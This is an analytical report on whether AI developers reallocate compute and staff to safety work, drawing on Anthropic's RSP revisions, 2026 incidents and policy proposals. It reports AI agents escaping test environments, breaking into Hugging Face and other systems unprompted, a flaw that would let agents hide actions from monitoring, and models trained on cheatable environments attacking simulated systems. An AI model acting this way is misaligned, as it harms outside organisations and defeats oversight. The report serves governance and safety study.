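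Most of these policies also tie their commitments to capability thresholds, which the developer checks by testing the model, rather than to a declared incident. A theft of weights or an escape from a test environment would not by itself cross such a threshold, so a company could go through a serious emergency without activating any of its if-then commitments.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic kept the pledge through several revisions. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model only if tests showed that it was far enough from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities or if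 the stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic ended the unconditional pledge in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

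Two promises to delay remain in version 3.4, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until it can match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

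The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped its policy would become an industry standard or shape legislation, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that only some of this had worked out.

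This argument is strong against a long pause by one company, but weaker against a promise to move a few percent of compute into safety research. A company that kept such a promise would stay near the frontier and do more of the research that Anthropic says it wants to protect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without replacing it with a smaller one of this kind. It also gave up much of the indirect pressure to pay for safeguards, although it hopes the Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" for work that needs sacrifices from other parts of the company.

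Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In April 2026 thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments, and that dropping them made future coordination harder between developers and with governments. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the pledge in practice. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the company could have made its original pledge conditional on its rivals but wrote it as unconditional. In a second post under the same title, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

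Karnofsky, who had helped invent if-then commitments and encouraged companies to adopt them, had joined Anthropic by then and argued for the rewrite. According to thezvi, he now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A doubling means two years of progress in one. If AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

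Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half. AI would have doubled the pace relative to progress without it, but Anthropic reasoned that this trend need not lead to further acceleration. The details mattered because the company was already close to the threshold. METR calculated from an unredacted Anthropic report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

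On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for the security projects, near-complete logging of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal red-teaming. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and on 6 October it finished a red-teaming goal for its chemical and biological weapons safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. At least part of this work was therefore under way or complete before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

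The declaration probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything either. It would have required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was about to build a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such rivals were safe, and it's hard to see how Anthropic could have had either in late 2026. Anthropic was using its discretion when it postponed training its next model and moved more staff to safety work at the end of November. Under a new condition reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it will extend the delay if it judges its progress on security by January to be unsatisfactory.

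### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 as a group of people with no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to elect some of the directors. Anthropic must publish any new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice.

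The Trust gained several powers in April 2026. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. The Trust and the board must also both approve when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals already impose similar risks, so the Trust can veto those decisions. But it can't veto changes to the policy itself, so the board could remove these powers after only consulting it. The trustees' best protection against this is probably their influence over who sits on the board.

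California's SB 53 may offer some protection because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. However, Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI published a separate framework for them in May 2026, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may fall outside the law.

Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive both when it made its pledge to pause and when it dropped the pledge. Some of the people around him had changed, including Karnofsky, who was not at the company in 2023, but the leadership had not been replaced. This suggests that OpenAI's compute pledge might not have survived even if the people who cared most about it had stayed in charge, rather than losing influence and leaving.

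The timing fits the time-inconsistency problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. The pledge was easy to keep while dangerous models were years away, and Anthropic withdrew it as they came closer. But Anthropic had also learned in the meantime that governments were slow to act and that rivals were not bound by similar rules. An outsider cannot tell how much of the decision came from this new evidence and how much from the growing difficulty of keeping the promise.

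### The case for allowing revisions

Anthropic's early thresholds included some poor guesses, which is a strong argument against a policy that nobody can change. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently to a specified degree. Anthropic later concluded that this level of ability did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. A three-month deadline for evaluations had also led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. A company held to the original text would have assigned scarce staff to the wrong risks. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include terms for updating them.

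Still, some parts of a promise go out of date faster than others. Researchers may need to redefine a trigger such as "automated research" every few months, but a promise of ten percent of a company's chips for 60 days depends much less on the state of the science. A developer could keep the right to update the trigger but agree to reduce the amount only with an outside body's consent or a year's notice. The outside body would also have to approve any change that made the trigger harder to meet. Otherwise, the company could avoid ever having to deliver the chips by changing the trigger.

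## What developers reallocated after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents running on their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Neither company had promised in advance to move compute or staff after such an event, so their responses show what developers do without a commitment. Both stopped some training and testing and assigned people to security work. Neither has published how much compute it moved into safety research. Anthropic promised compute to the US government that summer, but this resulted from a separate dispute over export controls.

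### OpenAI's pauses

In mid-July, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on two OpenAI models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began containing it before learning that OpenAI was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI began shutting systems down on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day.

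Most of the measures below affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI described the summer's measures in its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in two posts from September.

| Start, 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | When work resumed | What OpenAI reported about the compute |
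| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Job by job, under new controls | No figure |
| After 20 July | RL on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | Most Astra-class RL compute used up to 6 August went to testing the new safeguards |
| By 18 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | 28 August | No figure |
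| 7 August | Astra work outside higher-security environments | As each job moved to a secure environment | Most of the freed compute went to other models |
| 20 September | RL and internal inference on frontier models | 1 October | No figure, though agents spent part of the pause testing the defences |

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. It told the White House it would delay Astra, but a White House official described this as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

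The restriction on Astra was the only measure that clearly followed from a published rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards both during development and before release once a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, imposing the restriction 25 days before its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold.

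However, Astra had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and no comparable rule covered that incident. OpenAI later described the July pause as following from its general commitment to slow or stop when continuing would be unacceptably risky. Under that commitment, the company decides what is unacceptable. In August it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

One procedure introduced that summer resembles an advance commitment on a small scale. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. The procedure has a trigger, a deadline, people with authority to act, and a default of pausing when they are unsure. But it doesn't reassign the paused job's chips to anyone else.

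The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

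A day earlier METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside evaluators the following month.

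OpenAI may well pause again. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The phrase "as needed" sets no threshold, and OpenAI could withhold a training run without giving the chips to safety researchers.

### Where the freed compute went

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the week after 7 August in unusual detail. That week, RL compute for Astra-class work fell 59.2 percent, while RL compute for other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the other models started with about three times as much compute as Astra. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the RL compute in OpenAI's analysis, and the restriction freed about 15 percent of the total. About 13 of those 15 percentage points went to other models, and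 the remaining two left the analysed workloads.

If these RL workloads used a third of OpenAI's compute, the restriction would have freed about 5 percent of the company's total in one week. That would have been enough to double the compute for safety research in Gan's baseline, where safety research starts with 5 percent of a developer's compute.

OpenAI classified this compute by model, not by purpose, so some of the 13 points may have gone to safety experiments on other models. But OpenAI reported hearing of researchers who found new uses for compute they could no longer apply to restricted work, which seems more like individual teams filling a gap than a decision to expand safety research. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise" and suggested that debates about the pace of AI should consider how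 best to use it.

The Next Web took the episode as evidence that safety restrictions achieve little, even in a company that wants them to work. This criticism is fair if the aim was to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. But OpenAI's immediate aim was to keep a potentially dangerous model out of insecure environments, and it could do that while moving the chips to less dangerous models.

Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class RL compute went to testing safety and security improvements, though the total was sharply reduced. The tests helped OpenAI make its infrastructure safe enough for ordinary training to resume. This work was valuable, but it was closer to security engineering than to research on why the agents misbehaved. The breakdown shows that OpenAI can sort its runs by purpose, so it could presumably have published the share that went to alignment research in the weeks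 after 7 August.

Altman has made the broadest claim about a transfer. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to its new monitoring systems, as quoted by thezvi. He did not say how much compute moved or how much went to each. Monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much compute as the inference it covers, so a company could shift a lot of compute and still leave its alignment researchers with little more than they had before.

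More chips might not have helped those researchers much in August. Experiments on Astra, like other Astra work, needed the new high-security environments, and a significant number of jobs were waiting to move into them. OpenAI put safety and alignment work at the front of this queue. For researchers who needed access to Astra, an earlier place in the queue probably helped more than a larger quota of chips they couldn't yet use would have. A commitment written for this kind of emergency would therefore have to promise secure capacity built in advance, or the extra chips could sit idle.

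It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. The commentator Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, said the company acted out of self-interest, because models that hack their own test environments are less useful and create security and legal risks. Thezvi gave OpenAI more credit, and argued that a company has to start by taking precautions when they require little sacrifice. Both views imply that the summer of 2026 was a fairly easy test. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix its training environments, but it has much less reason to give 10 percent of its chips to safety researchers for 60 days, especially researchers at a rival company.

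### What Anthropic stopped, and whom it moved

Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter from US Representative Casar's office. The earliest incident, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests run in an outside organisation's environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

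Anthropic halted external tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly halted internal ones. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that both had resumed. If the external halt began with the review on 23 July, it lasted less than six weeks. For several weeks, the company also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules on which it trains models. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them or the company could deploy a better detector.

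During these pauses, Anthropic built a detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk cyber tests into stronger isolation and asked outside testers to adopt a set of precautions. It did not report how many people worked on these changes or what happened to the compute that the paused environments would have used. Anthropic decided on the pauses itself, and no published rule appears to have required them.

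Anthropic's best-documented transfer took place before any of this came to light. In early April, its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was an attractive target for attackers. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training and RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

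According to Anthropic's dates, it moved the 150 engineers more than three months before the July disclosures, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the move as part of the response to those disclosures.

This transfer had more of the parts of a proper commitment than anything OpenAI did that year. The teams that gave up staff and the work those staff moved to were identified, the number of engineers was roughly known, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return. But Anthropic had not promised the transfer in advance, and there was no trigger that an outsider could have checked. The transfer also moved staff but no chips, and most of the staff went to protecting Anthropic's systems rather than to alignment research.

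A second effort that April dealt more directly with model behavior. Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It froze all changes to the environments used in production for about a month, and the people who had built them spent that time testing and fixing them. It temporarily removed more than 10 percent of the environments because of problems. The engineers could start at once because they already knew the systems, which is harder to arrange when staff move between companies.

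To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other simulated systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, and the company believes its April repairs are a major reason for the difference. This is encouraging evidence that moving staff to safety work helps, but Anthropic was assessing its own work, and the experiment did not compare its models with and without the repairs.

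The spring effort also missed evaluations, where the incidents occurred. Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked them, especially those run by outside organisations. The first intrusion happened in the same month that the engineers moved. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. A commitment that fixes years in advance where every extra person will work could repeat this mistake. It would be safer to fix only the number of people in advance and let whoever investigates the incident decide where they work.

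OpenAI and Anthropic at first disagreed publicly about whether they needed to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were sound enough for it to continue. By the end of August, Anthropic was calling for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. It still acted alone on 30 November, delaying its next model and moving more staff to safety work.

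### The export controls and a promise of compute

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could access either model. Lawyers at Spencer Fane report that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

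The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that less capable models it tested, including one from a rival, could find the same software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the government's action was close to a false activation, an emergency response without a real emergency. It was also unclear who could end the response. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), in late June the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return after other agencies had judged it safe.

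The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief compute officer. According to Spencer Fane, the government restored access based on three commitments by Anthropic, none of which mentions compute: to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on procedures for releasing models, and to report malicious activity.

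In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its announcement of the same day, Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research", along with dedicated teams to work on priorities it shares with the government. The announcement gives no amount, start date or duration, and refers only to "government partners" without specifying which agency would control the compute. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a natural candidate, since it had already tested Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic did not name it.

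"Significant" could cover a wide range. Anthropic had the use of at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A thousand of them might transform a small government testing team's work but would be at most 0.1 percent of Anthropic's capacity, while ten percent would be at least 100,000. Both amounts would fit the wording, so an official disappointed by the smaller one would have trouble showing that Anthropic had broken its commitment.

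It is unclear whether the government demanded the compute. Spencer Fane includes it among the things Anthropic agreed to in return for getting its models back. Anthropic describes its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the company may have volunteered the compute to improve relations. Either way, it announced the promise on the day the controls ended, when the government could shut down its newest models again.

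Lutnick's letter reserves the government's right to restore the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Losing the right to serve foreign customers could cost Anthropic far more than the 10 million dollars a day in the example clause. But the threat is poorly defined as a penalty for withholding compute. The compute is not among the three commitments that Spencer Fane lists, and the letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls. The government could also restore them after Anthropic had delivered all the compute, by deciding that circumstances had changed.

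In June 2026 the government accepted a promise of "significant" compute, with no number of chip-hours, named agency or end date. It may have asked for these details and settled for less, or it may not have asked. It could have asked for them in a quieter year. Anthropic had two models offline and good reason to finish quickly, which gave the government unusual bargaining power but little time to work out how it would use the chips. The compute is promised for government testing and research, which could mean testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. It would not necessarily go to alignment research or to another developer in an emergency.

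### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. OpenAI signed nine days into its September pause, two days before it resumed training. The accord could have set reallocation terms for several developers at once, but none of its four voluntary commitments on controls and oversight covers what a company should do with its compute when it stops a training run.

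A signatory in the same situation as OpenAI in August could therefore restrict a dangerous model, let other models use most of the freed chips and still comply with all four commitments. The accord would help more if a company had already promised its safety teams a specific number of chip-hours. The outside assessor that the accord calls for, if given access to the company's scheduler records, could then check whether the teams had received them. The board committee that receives the reports would learn of any shortfall from someone other than the executives who caused it.

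## The 2026 proposals for moving compute at a threshold

OpenAI had no rule for what to do with the chips it freed by restricting Astra in August 2026. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would provide such a rule. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants the US government to set minimum amounts of compute for customer inference and safety research. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would give companies incentives to redirect compute and staff once automated AI research becomes too risky. The economist Li Gan modelled which activity the compute should come from. All three proposals depend mainly on how capable AI has become, not on a declared incident.

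The AI Futures Project and the Institute for Progress were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They feared that once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve.

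### Serving customers first, then compute floors

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a temporary stop to capability research as a first step. The government would require developers to use their compute only for customer inference and leave idle any chips that customers didn't need. Companies would keep their revenue but have no compute for training new models. The group drew up its plan in about a week and calls it tentative.

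This rule is simple enough to impose quickly, but it has gaps. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect and use it afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Safety teams would lose their chips too, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants an emergency to help safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for these teams, but expects this to complicate the rule because safety research is hard to separate from capability research.

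Inspectors could check compliance partly from outside the software. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests limiting the data flowing through the cables between server racks. By its estimate, a rack with the capacity of about 100 H100s needs roughly 20 kilobytes of input a second to serve customers. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore barely affect customer service, while large training runs need racks to exchange far more data. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work to see whether the outputs match.

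The AI Futures Project would replace the stop with two minimums as soon as auditors were ready. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customer inference and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. For OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, this would mean at least 1.19 million for customers, at least 425,000 for safety research and at most 85,000 for capability research. The safety minimum alone is two and a half times the loan in the example clause, and the requirement has no end date.

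The idea of a minimum share for safety goes back to at least 2024, when, as Gan notes, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project added a minimum share for customers, so companies could earn money from chips they could no longer use for training. Its proposal would also let a company meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which is one of the few provisions in any of these proposals that would move compute between organisations.

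The customer floor needs extra rules because a company could disguise research as sales. It could sell capacity to a friendly firm, let that firm run the tasks and grading that reinforcement learning requires, and buy back the results as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on records of customer use. Auditors with roughly the same access as senior employees would check where the compute went. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough.

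Customers might not be able to use 70 percent of the compute. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to more than double. Anthropic has told investors that demand exceeds its capacity, but not by how much. Chips that customers did not want would sit idle, and Gan points out that idle capacity is worth nothing to customers.

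### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

A safety floor is hard to enforce because much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and a better product. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could tell the two kinds of work apart. It proposes an easier test, in which auditors check whether the company has published the code and results of everything it ran on its safety compute.

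Suppose a developer can spend 10 million dollars of compute to find a training method that would be worth 30 million if its rivals didn't have it. The experiment is well worth running on ordinary compute. If the developer used safety compute, it would still pay the 10 million but would have to publish the method, and its rivals would get it for free. It could still do capability research on safety compute, but would have little reason to.

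Requiring companies to publish everything could also hinder safety research. The most useful experiments often involve a company's newest models and production code, which it would not want to reveal. Safety teams would probably work on older or simpler systems instead, and their findings might not apply to the newest models. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish results by default but let them withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress was still published.

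The group would start with a safety floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability research. Auditors and companies would adjust the exceptions until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress. The government could then raise the floor to 25 percent. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, so the starting floor would probably require little of Anthropic beyond publication.

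thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, liked the idea of a safety floor but saw "obvious problems pinning down what that means". The publication rule answers part of this objection. It discourages companies from disguising capability research, but it doesn't make them do good safety research. A company that resented the floor could fill it with large, cheap experiments that nobody needed and publish every result. Published capability advances would also help all developers, including those in China, even if they gave no single company an advantage. The AI Futures Project allows for this kind of leakage when it models the floors, assuming that the safety compute advances capability as much as another 5 percent of capability research would.

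It also considers a more conventional rule that could work about as well as requiring publication. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the floor. Companies could keep their code private, but auditors would have to make the judgments that the publication rule is meant to avoid.

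### Older models and a monthly risk ceiling

The government could limit which models help with AI research, rather than limit compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have access to a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, and any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor would be delayed. The rule would slow research very little if AI speeds it up only slightly, but much more if progress became explosive, so sceptics of fast progress might accept it.

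A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that new capabilities could build up for months without real-world evidence about whether the models behave well, and that regulators would have trouble deciding when a model's training had ended. Developers often continue to train a model after its first release, so it could be unclear whether the nine months had begun.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run option is to cap the risk each company may create. Several independent assessors, with employee-level access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming month causes an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project concedes that this risk is enormously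 high, and contrasts it with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

They still prefer the risk ceiling to fixed compute shares. A developer that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself should take the model out of service, and a risk ceiling would give the developer a strong reason to do so. Under a 25 percent safety floor, the developer could comply fully while leaving the model running. They also object that fixed shares cause most of the delay early, when models are relatively weak. They would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and capable AI systems can help with safety research.

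The ceiling's weakness is that it depends on judgment. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Assessors focused on the next month might also give little credit for research that takes three years to produce results. Compute shares are easier to check and apply equally to every company. thezvi was most interested in the ceiling despite this difficulty, and thought a safety floor could complement it.

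Readers also doubted that the government could impose any of these rules in time. One argued that no existing statute clearly covers compute shares and estimated that an enforceable rule under a new law would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both could be right, because a law passed in days still needs auditors, definitions and access to the companies. Readers pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just as an audit was about to restrict training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter.

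The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be justified once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. It calls this milestone Automated Coder, and its members' median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be good now, but they agree on an immediate trial, ideally with a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent, so that working versions are ready at short notice. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped, which constrains how long the United States could slow down alone.

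### Thresholds and incentives

The Institute for Progress is more cautious about slowing research. Its August 2026 report argues that AI companies have made real progress toward automating their own research, but that nobody knows how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. Under its version of pacing, experts would first identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and talent out of that research.

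The resources could go to wider use of existing AI, such as running models for customers and building new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. The Institute's definition of safety work covers making models safer and strengthening society's defences, for example by fixing vulnerable software or detecting new diseases earlier. These uses go beyond safety research, and the Institute would count it as a success even if a company responded to a threshold by moving every freed chip to paying customers.

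It proposes five criteria for any policy in this area. The table applies them to the AI Futures Project's floors, a comparison the Institute did not make.

| Institute for Progress criterion | How the 70 and 25 percent floors compare |
| --- | --- |
| Target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Poorly: they restrict nearly all capability research at a frontier developer |
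| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Well: customers get most of the compute |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Mixed: customers get more capacity now but better models later |
| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Well among US developers, but Chinese developers would be exempt |
| Avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse | Fairly well: auditors would mostly measure compute use and check publication |

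The Institute's own plan does better on the first criterion, but it leaves most of the terms open, including what the thresholds should be, how much compute should move, how quickly, and who would decide that a company had crossed a threshold. It also lists as an open question whether the US government should try to influence where the resources go. Crossing a threshold would first lead to "consideration of efforts" to reallocate resources, so nobody would be required to give up chips.

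The report also doesn't settle on an incentive. Its most concrete suggestion is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could sign contracts that subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. The Institute wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year. Ten percent of Anthropic's compute costs about $5 million a day, so the entire budget would cover about 17 days. A serious subsidy would need far more money. As a possible source, Gan cites the economist Charles Jones, who has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

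These omissions are partly deliberate. The Institute does not think the evidence yet justifies reallocation, and it recommends that CAISI first write guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would set risk thresholds and if-then commitments, and include plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the blog Noahpinion, presented this and the report's other recommendations as steps worth taking under uncertainty.

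The guidelines would be useful even if they weren't binding. When OpenAI's researchers had spare compute in August, a written plan could have shown them which safety projects were ready to use it. But the Institute treats planning as the main benefit and says companies needn't follow the plan exactly, so a developer could still keep its chips on capability research.

### Who should give up the compute

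Gan's working paper from November 2026 examines which activity should give up compute for extra safety research, a choice the other proposals leave mostly to companies. He models one developer from the Automated Coder milestone until its AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer starts with the 50/5/45 split of compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during the 18 months.

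Capability research advances in proportion to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share of compute slows its pace to about 71 percent of what it was. The value customers get from their compute also follows a square root, so they lose more value from each chip taken away when they have fewer left.

The table applies Gan's formulas to two ways of raising the safety share from 5 to 15 percent. He did not report these transfers.

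| | Ten points from customers | Ten points from capability research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research / safety research / customers | 50 / 15 / 35 percent | 40 / 15 / 45 percent |
| Rate of safety learning | 37 percent faster | 37 percent faster |
| Pace of capability research | Unchanged | 11 percent slower at first |
| End of the period | 18 months | 19.3 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | About 57 percent | About 53 percent |
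| Lost customer services | 12 percent | 13 or 24 percent |

The last row gives the loss as a share of the value of all the services customers would have received in the original 18 months. Customers who give up the compute keep 35 of their 45 points. The square root of 35/45 is 0.88, so they lose 12 percent of the value.

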